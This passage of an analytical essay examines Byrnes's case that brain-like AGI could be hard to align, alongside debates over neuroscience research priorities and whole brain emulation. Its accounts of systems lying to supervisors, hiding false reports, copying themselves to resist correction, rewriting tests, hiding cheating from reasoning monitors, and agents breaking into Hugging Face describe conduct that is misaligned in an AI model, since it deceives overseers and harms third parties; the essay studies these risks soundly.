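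Specialists disagree about this. Byrnes counts Hawkins and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as probable supporters. He counts the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum as an opponent, along with most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. The opponents think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised machinery or knowledge, so a baby starts well ahead of a random network.

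Research on faces supports both camps. Newborn babies turn towards face-like patterns, which looks like inborn knowledge. In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson attributed this to older structures beneath the cortex, which would direct the baby's gaze and so give the cortex plenty of faces to learn from. O'Reilly cites their work to support the view that the cortex learns from scratch. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to them. On the other side, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found in 2020 that when people blind from birth feel a face with their hands, they show face responses in roughly the usual place. Inherited wiring must therefore have a good deal of influence over which area learns what.

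The first premise thus has experimental support for perception, but there is much less evidence about the brain areas that handle planning and social life. The argument holds even if Pinker is largely right, because a developer who copies only the learning rule omits whatever knowledge evolution built in. The copy might learn more slowly than a child, but it would not be any kinder. The premise matters only if general intelligence requires the inborn knowledge. In that case the learning rule alone would not produce AGI, so publishing it would be less dangerous.

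### Where its aims would come from

Byrnes takes his model of motivation from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) uses the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. A program like this gets better and better at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the programmer swaps the two signs, it becomes extremely good at losing, although almost none of its code has changed. If the reward is always zero, it keeps making random moves forever.

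Experiments on rodents suggest that animal brains have something similar. Small groups of cells in the hypothalamus set off whole patterns of behaviour, including aggression and parenting. In 2011, Dayu Lin and colleagues made male mice attack an inflated glove by stimulating one such group. One of the best-understood groups controls hunger, an innate drive. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes writes that these cells produce the feeling of hunger, begin to reward the cortex for getting food, and at the same time reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

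Not every neuroscientist agrees that the brain runs on reinforcement learning. Byrnes told a reader who challenged him on this that the point was controversial and that much depended on the definition. His argument needs only the loose, well-established version from psychology, in which animals tend to repeat what has been rewarding. His claim that friendship and a sense of justice come from the hypothalamus and brainstem in the same way as hunger is a bigger step. He bases it on the rodent work, on how RL programs behave, and on the philosophical principle that no one can work out what to want from facts alone.

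Hawkins divides the brain similarly but draws the opposite conclusion. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and that such a model has no goals or emotions of its own. He attributes fear, greed and the urge to survive to older parts of the brain, which he thinks engineers have no reason to copy. He therefore expects that a machine with only a cortex would have no drive to seize power. He accepts that a useful machine needs goals, and he expects its designers to supply safe ones.

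Hawkins is right about the cortex on its own, and Byrnes agrees with him that far. Without a steering subsystem, Byrnes writes, the cortex can only learn to predict what its senses will report. A pure predictor could be useful without any reward, for instance to forecast the weather. But companies also want machines that get things done. Byrnes imagines unlimited copies of Jeff Bezos for a dollar an hour, each told to found a company and make it grow, and he expects developers to try to build them. Such a machine has to prefer some outcomes to others. Hawkins's argument therefore shows that a cortical learning algorithm is harmless until somebody gives it a goal, and the AI industry already trains its models with rewards. The safety of the finished machine depends on whether its designers know how to specify a safe goal. Byrnes calls Hawkins's treatment of that question cursory and flawed,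 though he credits him for addressing it at all.

### Can anyone write down kindness?

A reward function is ordinary code, and Byrnes complains that hardly anyone studies what it should contain. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on choosing the reward, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study the cortex and mostly ignore the hypothalamus.

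Byrnes has tried to fill the gap with a theory of human social drives. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a brain circuit for them, and *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's effects into four kinds of reward. "Sympathy reward" makes people feel good when they believe a friend is happy and bad when they believe the friend is suffering. "Approval reward" makes people feel good when they believe that someone they admire thinks well of them. The other two reverse these signals for enemies, making people enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights.

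The difficult part of the theory is explaining why people care about a friend who is out of sight. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares this to the fear of spiders. If evolution had built in a penalty only for seeing a large spider, a person could close their eyes to feel better and would soon learn that an unseen spider is no problem. He thinks the brain avoids this mistake with an extra learning system that comes before the reward signal. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch train that system to recognize what it is like to be with a person. When nobody is there, the system stops learning but continues to respond, so thinking of an absent friend in pain still hurts. An ordinary RL program would gradually learn that harming absent people brings no penalty.

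No one has yet found this circuit in a human brain. Byrnes only expects that a small group of cells produces something like the drive to feel admired, as one does for hunger. A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) also objected that approval reward could explain why people keep enforcing a norm but not why they started, especially when breaking it harms nobody, as with unfashionable clothes. In response, Byrnes proposed a revised version in which social patterns first arise for other reasons and approval then sustains them.

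In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes raises a more fundamental challenge. She questions the standard view that people inherit mental and motivational machinery specialised for handling social rules, and argues that a cultural-evolutionary account fits the evidence better. If she is right, a machine that learned as people do might pick up norms from the society around it without a special circuit. That would considerably weaken Byrnes's case about norms. But knowing and following rules is different from caring whether someone suffers, so compassion could still have an innate basis even if norm-following does not.

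Byrnes's explanation of human kindness is thus mostly theory. His claim that programmers cannot yet write a reward function for kindness is better supported. Critics seldom say that anyone has written one, and generally argue instead that it is unnecessary.

### A worked example: the approval button

Suppose a company uses a brain-like system to manage its customer accounts. Each evening a supervisor reads the system's report and presses an "approve" button if the day went well. The programmers also want the system to be honest, so they set the reward at +1 for each approval and −10 each time the supervisor catches a false statement. The button comes from Byrnes's *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), and the numbers are invented for illustration.

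On some days the system fails at a task. If it admits the failure, the supervisor doesn't press the button, and the reward is 0. If it lies, the supervisor catches it with probability q and otherwise presses the button. The expected reward for the lie is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q

Early in training the system lies clumsily. If the supervisor catches half its lies, a lie is worth −4.5 on average, so the system learns to admit its failures and the programmers conclude that it is honest. But it gradually learns what the supervisor checks. Once q, the chance of catching a lie, falls below 1/11, or about 9%, lying is worth more than honesty. At 1%, a lie is worth 0.89. The programmers could raise the penalty to 100, but that would only lower the threshold to about 1%.

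The programmers meant to penalise lies, but even bug-free code can penalise only the lies that the supervisor notices. Byrnes points out that "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" are the same instruction to an RL system.

A system that could plan months ahead would find more drastic options. Byrnes suggests putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of any proposed reward function. For the button, this brings up strategies such as kidnapping the supervisor's children to keep the approvals coming. Other rewards have similar loopholes, as these examples adapted from Byrnes's posts show.

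| Reward given when | What the programmers hope for | What would also earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor smiles | Friendly, useful behaviour | Flattery, or anything else that produces a smile |
| People are happy | Concern for people's welfare | Drugging people by force |
| Software passes its tests | Software that works | Replacing the tests with ones that always pass |
| An AI judge gives a high score | Behaviour a sensible judge would like | Text that tricks the judge |

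There is good evidence that RL programs exploit such loopholes. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, maintains a long list of cases. In one, a program was evolved to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. It learned to request moves so far away that its opponent's software crashed, so it won by default. But because programs like this had no model of a supervisor or an outside world, these cases do not show that a system with a broad understanding of the world would act against its own supervisor.

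The best objection to the example is that a system need not come to want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward only strengthens whatever habits of thought came before it. A system that earned its early rewards by being honest might come to value honesty for its own sake, roughly as many people have, and might then refuse to lie even when it could get away with it.

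Byrnes thinks AI built on the brain's design could be hard to align. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers stopping part of the training once good motives have formed, before worse ones replace them. He doubts that the good ones would come first. He expects a predictive learner to pick up "seeming honest" sooner than "being honest", because the supervisor's immediate reaction depends on how the system seems. This is a plausible guess about learning speeds, and researchers could test it on small systems. Byrnes adds that a system could pursue a muddle of aims other than reward and still be dangerous. For example, a machine that wanted many kinds of office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips.

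### Why later correction might fail

When an RL program behaves badly, researchers routinely turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for some time, while systems become more impressive and more profitable. He expects it to fail when a system can plan well enough to foresee the correction.

Suppose the programmers in the accounts example become suspicious and decide to replace the button with a monthly audit. A capable planner aiming for approvals could predict that the audit would mean fewer of them. It would then have a reason to hide its false reports, appear cooperative, and perhaps save a copy of itself where the programmers could not edit it. It could do this without hating its programmers, simply by foreseeing an obstacle and planning around it. Byrnes compares this with taking an umbrella in case it rains.

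Byrnes sees a further difficulty, which is that such systems choose a plan by a learned estimate of how good it is and receive the actual reward only after carrying it out. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because their learned values reject it in advance, even though taking it would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, to change their future rewards to suit their present values. People admire this in each other, but a programmer would not want a machine to protect its current aims from a new reward function in the same way. A penalty would also come too late if the machine's plan was to copy itself onto outside computers, because it would already have done so.

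Many people reply that weaker systems would misbehave first and give developers time to learn. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes accepts this for the sake of argument but says developers could see the problem without knowing how to fix it. The programmer of the noughts-and-crosses player could patch each exploit because the program could not respond. The patches did not improve the program's aims, and it was safe because it was weak. Byrnes thinks a century of warnings would not help if developers learned only to restrain bad motives and not to produce good ones.

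This step of the argument is mostly theory, since no one has built a system that can reliably outplan its developers. It also assumes that developers would carry on after a warning, when they could refuse to deploy the system. Byrnes's answer is again competition from less careful companies. He doesn't claim that resistance to correction is inevitable, since it comes from preferences about how the world ends up, and a system could have other preferences too. He has suggested scoring every plan on whether it achieves the goal and whether people remain in control while it is under way, and choosing only plans that do well on both. No one has yet worked out how to teach a machine a definition of "people remain in control" that it can't interpret too loosely.

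### What humans prove

Humans are the obvious counterexample, since most of them don't lie, steal and kill whenever they could get away with it. Byrnes agrees, and so he thinks the alignment problem probably has a solution. But he disagrees with critics who conclude that a machine that learned as people do would automatically develop decent values.

Critics often suggest raising the machine like a child, but Byrnes replies that some sociopaths grow up in loving families. A 2005 twin study by Essi Viding and colleagues supports him. They attributed to genes about two-thirds of the difference between seven-year-olds with unusually callous, unemotional traits and other children. Upbringing clearly matters too, but it seems to act on a disposition the child already has. Byrnes also doubts that a good childhood would have lasting effects on a machine that never stops learning. Parents can shape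 a child's behaviour at home, but a grown child living elsewhere years later keeps the habits that work there.

A developer might instead copy the social drives. Byrnes has spent years on that plan and acknowledges its weaknesses. He writes in *Notes on technical alignment* that sympathy reward alone might produce a machine that strapped everyone to tables on heroin drips, because it would care only about pleasure. Approval reward might restrain it, because people who want approval also come to take pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes. But a very powerful machine that craved admiration could brainwash people into admiring it. The machine might also extend sympathy too narrowly or too widely, as people do when they ignore a stranger's suffering or worry about a teddy bear's feelings.

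Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether kindness would survive a great difference in power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A machine that nobody could catch would not face that deterrent. But he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right, so fear of disapproval cannot fully explain his honesty. He now thinks some motives, such as pride in being truthful, could hold up even under extreme power, but only if the designers set them up correctly. He says his plan might work.

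The human example is therefore good evidence that brain-like learning is compatible with decent values, at least among beings of roughly equal strength who can punish one another. People with unchecked power have a much worse record. Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew as one exception, who in his view remained sane and humble through thirty years of great power in Singapore, but an AI designer would want such outcomes to be more likely than they have been historically.

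### Using neuroscience to make AI safer

In the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues treat the brain as a source of safety methods. They note that humans are the only known generally intelligent agents, and that people cope well with unfamiliar conditions, usually explore without injuring themselves, understand what others mean and cooperate. They evaluate several ways to give AI the same strengths: imitating the brain's representations and architecture, building robust senses and movement from recordings of brains and bodies, fine-tuning AI on brain data, using neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems, and scaling up architectures inspired by cognitive science.

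Researchers have tried some of these ideas, with mixed results. In 2020, before the roadmap, Joel Dapello and colleagues put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex at the front of image-recognition networks, which made the networks harder to fool with subtly altered pictures. But the macaque study by Muzellec and Kar suggests that current networks are still less brain-like than they look, so it is hard to know how much a closer match would improve safety.

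Fine-tuning on brain data has also produced gains, mainly in ability. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva fine-tuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and reported in 2025 that the models became better at tasks that depend on meaning. The experiment at Peking and Tsinghua universities improved language models' logic. Neither result shows that a model acquired better motives. The results also complicate the claim that neuroscience makes AI safer, because a method that improves reasoning is useful to any developer, including careless ones.

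Interpretability has had the most practical success so far. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a network that represents natural images with as few active units as possible develops units much like cells in the visual cortex. In 2024 Anthropic used a later version of that method to extract millions of recognisable concepts from one of its language models, and could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a concept. This gives developers a way to inspect a system's internal state as well as its behaviour.

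Such work is compatible with Byrnes's argument. A machine could see the world much as a person does, resist all images designed to fool it and still not care what happens to anyone. But better tools for finding concepts inside a network could help build the reward function for sympathy that he says is missing, since that function has to detect when the machine is thinking about a person in pain. Byrnes leans towards using interpretability for this.

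### How language models differ

Byrnes's warnings are about brain-like AGI. He thinks that language models are a different kind of system and, for now, mostly a safer one. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he asks why an AI produces a particular skilful output. He says the answer for a language model is 99% that a human would have written it in similar circumstances, while for a brain-like AGI it is 99% that the output is part of a plan the system wants to carry out because of its past and present rewards. These percentages express a strong opinion and are not measurements.

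Anonymous or pseudonymous critics who write about alignment online are often more hopeful about this than he is. *Alignment is proven tractable*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that most of the classic worries date from before about 2022, when nobody could convey to a computer what a person meant. Language models now understand vague requests fairly well, so the problem has become tractable, though not solved. If that is right, a developer could use a language model's judgments of a brain-like system as the reward, which would give the reward function something like common sense.

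Byrnes objects that a strong optimiser would learn to exploit the judge. He expects that a clever person paid to get high scores from a language model would, after years of practice, become an expert at manipulating it. Developers already use AI judges, and in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) he links them to models that present poor work as a success when the task is too hard for the judge to follow. But he also expects such a judge to prevent the crudest loopholes, because it can roughly follow what the instructions were meant to achieve. For moderately capable systems, an AI judge looks like a real improvement on a button. No one knows whether it would still work on a system much cleverer than itself.

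The same post weakens the contrast between language models and RL systems. Byrnes, who warns that language models are not his specialty, argues that each way of training them causes a different fault. Training by imitation passes on human vices, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife in 2023. Training on human approval produces flattery. Training on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, can produce a ruthless pursuit of the score. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He classes this and similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute as cheating.

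If Byrnes is right about the cause, the incident supports his general point about reward, because the agents did real harm that nobody had asked for. It also makes brain-like AGI seem less exceptional. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he maintains that most of what language models can do still comes from imitation. Readers of his earlier post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), replied that the growing use of reward in training may soon make studies of older models outdated. Byrnes answers in that post that he expects danger in either case. If language models level off, as he predicts, another kind of AI will replace them, and if developers use reward to push them far beyond human knowledge, they will become ruthless too.

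Byrnes defends this with a thought experiment. Someone seals millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checks whether they have invented new sciences, as humans did. To make progress, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that errors would pile up unless the models judged ideas by what they achieve, and that over the centuries this test would erode whatever decency the models had copied from people. One reader pointed out that humans in the box would also judge ideas by results, and their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. A good enough imitation of humans might also avoid becoming ruthless. Neither side has an experiment that settles the disagreement, which determines whether brain-like AGI is especially dangerous or only one version of a general problem.

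Language models also have the advantage that developers can read some of their reasoning, because many models write out intermediate steps in ordinary words before they answer. These steps are useful but not fully reliable. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to leave out the plan but kept cheating, much as the equation for the accounts system would predict.

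A brain-like AGI might not write anything down. Its knowledge would be stored in a vast, unlabeled learned model, and Byrnes doubts researchers could keep up with it. Some of that knowledge might be as hard to put into words as a charismatic salesperson's instincts. Even if people could work out what one entry meant through careful study, there would be millions more, and the system would keep changing them. Pausing the system for each inspection would give an advantage to competitors that didn't. Some researchers expect a brain-like model to be easier to interpret than a language model, but Byrnes thinks this comparison misses the point, because people would still have to understand either kind quickly enough for the understanding to be useful.

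The constant change is the clearest difference from most current language models. Because their parameters stay fixed, a developer can test a model for weeks and know that customers will get the same one. A brain-like system would keep learning, so test results would describe it only as it was when tested. Unlike a parent, the developer could save a copy every night, compare it with last month's, restore an older version or switch learning off. But switching off learning would remove the ability that made the system worth building. If Flourish puts a continuously learning model on a million consumer devices, there will be a million different models a year later, and the company will have tested none of them in its current state.

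## Choosing which parts of the brain to study first

Funders and laboratory heads can influence what their researchers discover by choosing what they look for. Once a laboratory has found a learning rule, it can only decide what to do with it. A group that spends five years studying the brainstem will have no cortical algorithm to publish, so nobody will need to trust its staff to keep one secret.

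In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea "differential technology development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It concerns the order in which the two arrive, so it does not require banning the dangerous technology forever, which is rarely possible. For example, a country that has a vaccine before an epidemic is much better off than one that gets the same vaccine afterwards.

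Byrnes applied the idea to neuroscience in 2023. He thought the best anyone could hope for was to do better than chance, because the exercise means predicting decades of research.

### The steering subsystem before the cortex

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. He would like researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem long before the cortex, so that they know how the brain calculates the rewards behind compassion before anyone has an algorithm powerful enough to need them. If they understand the cortex first, developers will be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI, and those who want to add a drive to be compassionate won't know how.

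He thinks neuroscience is heading for the opposite order, since the researchers interested in AI mostly ignore the hypothalamus. The cortex is probably also the easier problem, because much of it repeats one design, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small circuits that each do something different.

Byrnes also asked whether it would be better for the world to understand the cortex early or late. A later date gives alignment researchers more time, which he considers very important. It also makes it more likely that some other kind of AI reaches AGI first, but he did not find that clearly good or bad. Over time, chips will get cheaper, rivalry between countries may grow or fade, and there is some chance each year of an engineered pandemic. He could not tell whether these factors favored an early or a late discovery. He hoped it would come late because the extra time for alignment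 was the only consideration he found clear.

In 2026 Byrnes offered a test that a funder could apply to a single proposal: whether developers would need the discovery to build AGI, or only to align it. He was debating Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the comments on Benson-Tilsen's forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026). Byrnes complained that safety researchers often publish a discovery that alignment requires without noticing that AGI requires it too. Somebody would have published it before AGI anyway, so they have only brought AGI closer. But developers can build a capable system without knowing how the brain calculates its rewards, so nobody will necessarily work that out before AGI arrives, or ever, unless somebody sets out to.

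Benson-Tilsen replied that research on the steering subsystem is probably safe because it leaves out how intelligence works, but that it will fail for the same reason. He thinks nobody can understand what a very intelligent mind will end up wanting, or whether its values will survive as it learns and changes itself, without understanding how its intelligence works. Byrnes thinks this sets an impossible standard, since people hand the world to their children without proof of what the children will value in fifty years, and try to give them a good disposition. Benson-Tilsen answered that people can rely on this because their children are human. His objection has some force, since even a perfect account of sympathy in the brain would not show whether a machine's sympathy would last. But it is a reason to expect less from the research, not to think it harmful.

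### What a wiring map shows

Byrnes's advice is harder to follow when a project deals with both subsystems. Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, can help researchers study both, and Byrnes supports it.

His reason is that most connections in the cortex are the product of learning, so a map of it mainly records what one animal has learned and only indirectly how it learned it. Similarly, anyone can download an open language model and read every one of its parameters without finding out what procedure trained it. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex intensively for decades and already have the MICrONS map, so Byrnes expects another cortical map to add little. By contrast, much of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem is innate, and researchers want to know the circuit itself.

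Far more work also remains on the steering subsystem. In the 2026 debate, Byrnes estimated that it contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take three centuries. Cheap maps could help researchers choose the groups that matter most, such as those that might produce compassion, though they would not replace careful study of each group.

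The fruit fly offers a partial test of the distinction. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, Kristin Scott and colleagues turned it into a working model, as *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, explains. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires and resets when it reaches a threshold. In simplified form:

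τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, V₀ is its resting voltage, and τ sets how fast charge leaks away. The signal sⱼ(t) rises briefly when neuron j fires. The size of the weight wᵢⱼ comes from the number of synapses that j makes on i, and its sign depends on whether software predicts those synapses are excitatory or inhibitory. All neurons share one threshold and one leak rate, because nobody can measure these values for each cell.

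When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to MN9, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to feed. They then tested the model's predictions by activating the cells identified in the model in living flies. Some predictions held and others failed. So a map plus one crude equation captured part of an innate behaviour. But the model cannot learn, because nothing in the equation changes the connection weights wᵢⱼ. Byrnes would predict this.

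The fly result is less encouraging for Byrnes's hopes about the hypothalamus. Troitsky Variant points out that the map cannot show what happens when a chemical such as octopamine spreads through the fly's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) warns that electron microscopy captures very little molecular information. The hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells some distance away, so a wiring map alone may be less useful than he hopes in the region where he expects most from it. He would like maps that include neuropeptides and their receptors. He would prefer human maps because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

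Byrnes's claim that cortical maps reveal little about learning also gets weaker as maps get cheaper, because many maps together could show how wiring changes over time. Researchers already have about ten complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans*, covering five stages of development. If a laboratory could map the same patch of cortex in fifty mice that had learned a task and fifty that had not, the differences might reveal a good deal about the learning rule. IARPA and Flourish also disagree with Byrnes. IARPA paid for a cortical map, and Flourish is buying electron microscopes, because they expect to find algorithms that way. They may be wrong, but a funder should not assume that further cortical maps are harmless.

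### An emulated person as a safe AGI

Whole brain emulation, which copies one person's brain into a program, would avoid the question of which of the two subsystems to understand first, because it would reproduce both. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which produces the right outputs by any means. They imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. If the model were asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none, because it works the way the person's brain does.

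Emulation is attractive for AI safety because an emulated person would already have human drives, so no programmer would have to write compassion as code. A company can make ordinary AI more capable while neglecting its motives. This would be harder with emulation, because an emulation that works at all should already be close to the person it copies. Emulated researchers might also run faster than biological ones, or in many copies, and solve the alignment problem for other kinds of AI.

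Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, warned that emulation would not be a stable end state. Somebody would still build other AGI, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions. To illustrate with invented figures, say going straight to AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If emulation carries a 10% risk and AGI afterwards 15%, the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 23.5%, which is higher than the risk of going straight to AGI. If emulated researchers cut the later risk to 8%, the total falls to about 17%. Emulation is therefore worth having first only if it makes the next step much safer.

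People also dispute how safe the emulations themselves would be. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay pointed out that humans are not aligned with one another, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. An emulated person who could think a thousand times faster than everyone else would be a severe test of whether someone that powerful would treat others well. The emulation could also be mistreated. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, write that AI development should avoid both mistreating systems that merit moral consideration and building systems that threaten humanity. A digital copy of a person has about as strong a claim to such consideration as any program could have, and running ten thousand copies as unpaid safety researchers would be hard to defend.

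### Why partial success might be worse than failure

Benson-Tilsen accepts that a true emulation would be aligned, or mostly so, and would probably justify its own large risks. He objects to the partial brain emulations that researchers would produce long before they could emulate a whole person. These are models or methods that reproduce some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a person. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count as one.

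If these pieces are weak, the project has made little progress. If they are powerful, AI companies will combine them with their own methods and train the result to do whatever is profitable. Benson-Tilsen thinks that solving nearly every problem of emulation would be wonderful, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. Benson-Tilsen also thinks a project is much more likely to end up in that range.

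The argument depends on capability being easier to copy than decency. Benson-Tilsen wrote that a better version of his essay would cite medical cases, and some exist. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities but lied, stole and showed no remorse. Two patients are a small sample, and losing part of a brain is different from copying it badly. Still, the cases show that a brain can lose much of its moral behaviour while keeping most of its intelligence.

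The worry goes back at least to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom called it "technology coupling" when developing one technology tends to lead to another. He argued that promoting brain emulation might be a mistake even if emulation were safer than other AI, because the research could instead lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any individual's. He suspected that neuromorphic AI might be especially unsafe. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and others have suggested that the knowledge needed for emulation could produce powerful AI well before it produced an emulation.

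In theory, a single secret project could avoid the problem by releasing nothing until it had emulated a complete person. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could keep work on that scale secret for so many years. Staff leave, and news that something is possible helps rivals repeat it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a secret project would have to recruit many of them, and the others would notice.

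Another proposal is to copy the brain without trying to understand it. With a perfect scanner, engineers could in principle reproduce every atom without learning any of the brain's algorithms. Benson-Tilsen replies that a real project would need shortcuts, such as simplified neurons and small test models, and that a machine able to copy a whole brain can also copy a chunk of cortex. Byrnes doubts that blind copying is practical. He writes that if someone simulated a chip one transistor at a time, the fastest computer available could not run the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed. He concludes that the real danger is understanding the algorithm's logic, and that a raw copy is less worrying.

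Researchers might also reproduce only the fast electrical activity of neurons and leave out the slow chemical changes through which neurons learn. That would keep the learning rule from AI developers. But Benson-Tilsen says a brain copied this way might behave like the person for thirty seconds and go wrong within ten minutes, because it could not form new memories or ideas. He thinks it would be about as useful as today's language models.

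The proposal closest to current practice is to fill gaps in brain data with machine learning. Nobody can record every neuron in a human brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues suggest training models on small animals to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, then applying them to larger brains. They cite a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, which found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Benson-Tilsen objects that strength is only one of many properties, and that a model trained to fill in the rest will learn whatever works, whether or not human brains work that way. Each gap filled this way would make the product more capable but less certain to work like a human brain, and would show AI companies how to do the same.

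Stanford University has a similar project under way. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes that questions remain about its usefulness and feasibility. If the twin only learns to predict recordings, it will be a simulation with no guarantee of human motives.

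Several readers of the essay were more hopeful. One proposed starting with flies, then copying mice and small primates, and checking each copy against the living animal before trying a human. The reader doubted that an emulated mouse would ever become dangerous, however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen feared instead that somebody else would take the mouse cortex, multiply it many times over and train it. The same reader thought leaks hardly mattered, because AI companies have no trouble improving their systems without neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen answered that this also undermines the case for emulation. If an emulated person could do something that AI companies' systems cannot, the project will at some point have put that ability into a computer.

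That last reply is the best part of Benson-Tilsen's case, because it turns his opponents' main reason for wanting emulation into a reason for caution. But nobody has yet seen a partial emulation make an AI system more powerful. He concedes that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far and says this is because neuroscience has not got very far, which may be right. He also says that he formed his opinions recently and is nowhere near an expert in neuroscience. He accepts that racing to finish an emulation might make sense in one case, if Flourish or a similar group has already found the dangerous algorithms, because the project could then reveal little more.

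### How far mapping and simulation have got

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, who led their project.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest or most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
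| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with people still correcting the tracing | Circuits for eye movement and for holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Whole brain, with feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Whole cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons at 1/120 of normal speed |

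The numbers of simulated neurons make the human and mouse models look more realistic than they are. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran the human-scale model on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They estimated the wiring from one researcher's MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The mouse cortex model, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, includes far more biological detail, with 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. But its builders used databases of cell types and pathways and did not have the complete wiring of any one mouse.

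The fly has attracted the boldest claims. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, and showed it walking, grooming and feeding in a virtual world. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from 2024 work by Shiu and colleagues. The new part was the link to a simulated body, which Eon had not released. Other people downloaded the public fly map and connected it to Minecraft and a Nintendo gamepad. This shows how quickly strangers start experimenting with a public map, though none of this work gave the fly a memory or made AI more capable.

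The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and having people correct the tracing would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough. He relies on a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its connections, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and Google's PATHFINDER, which corrects tracing errors automatically.

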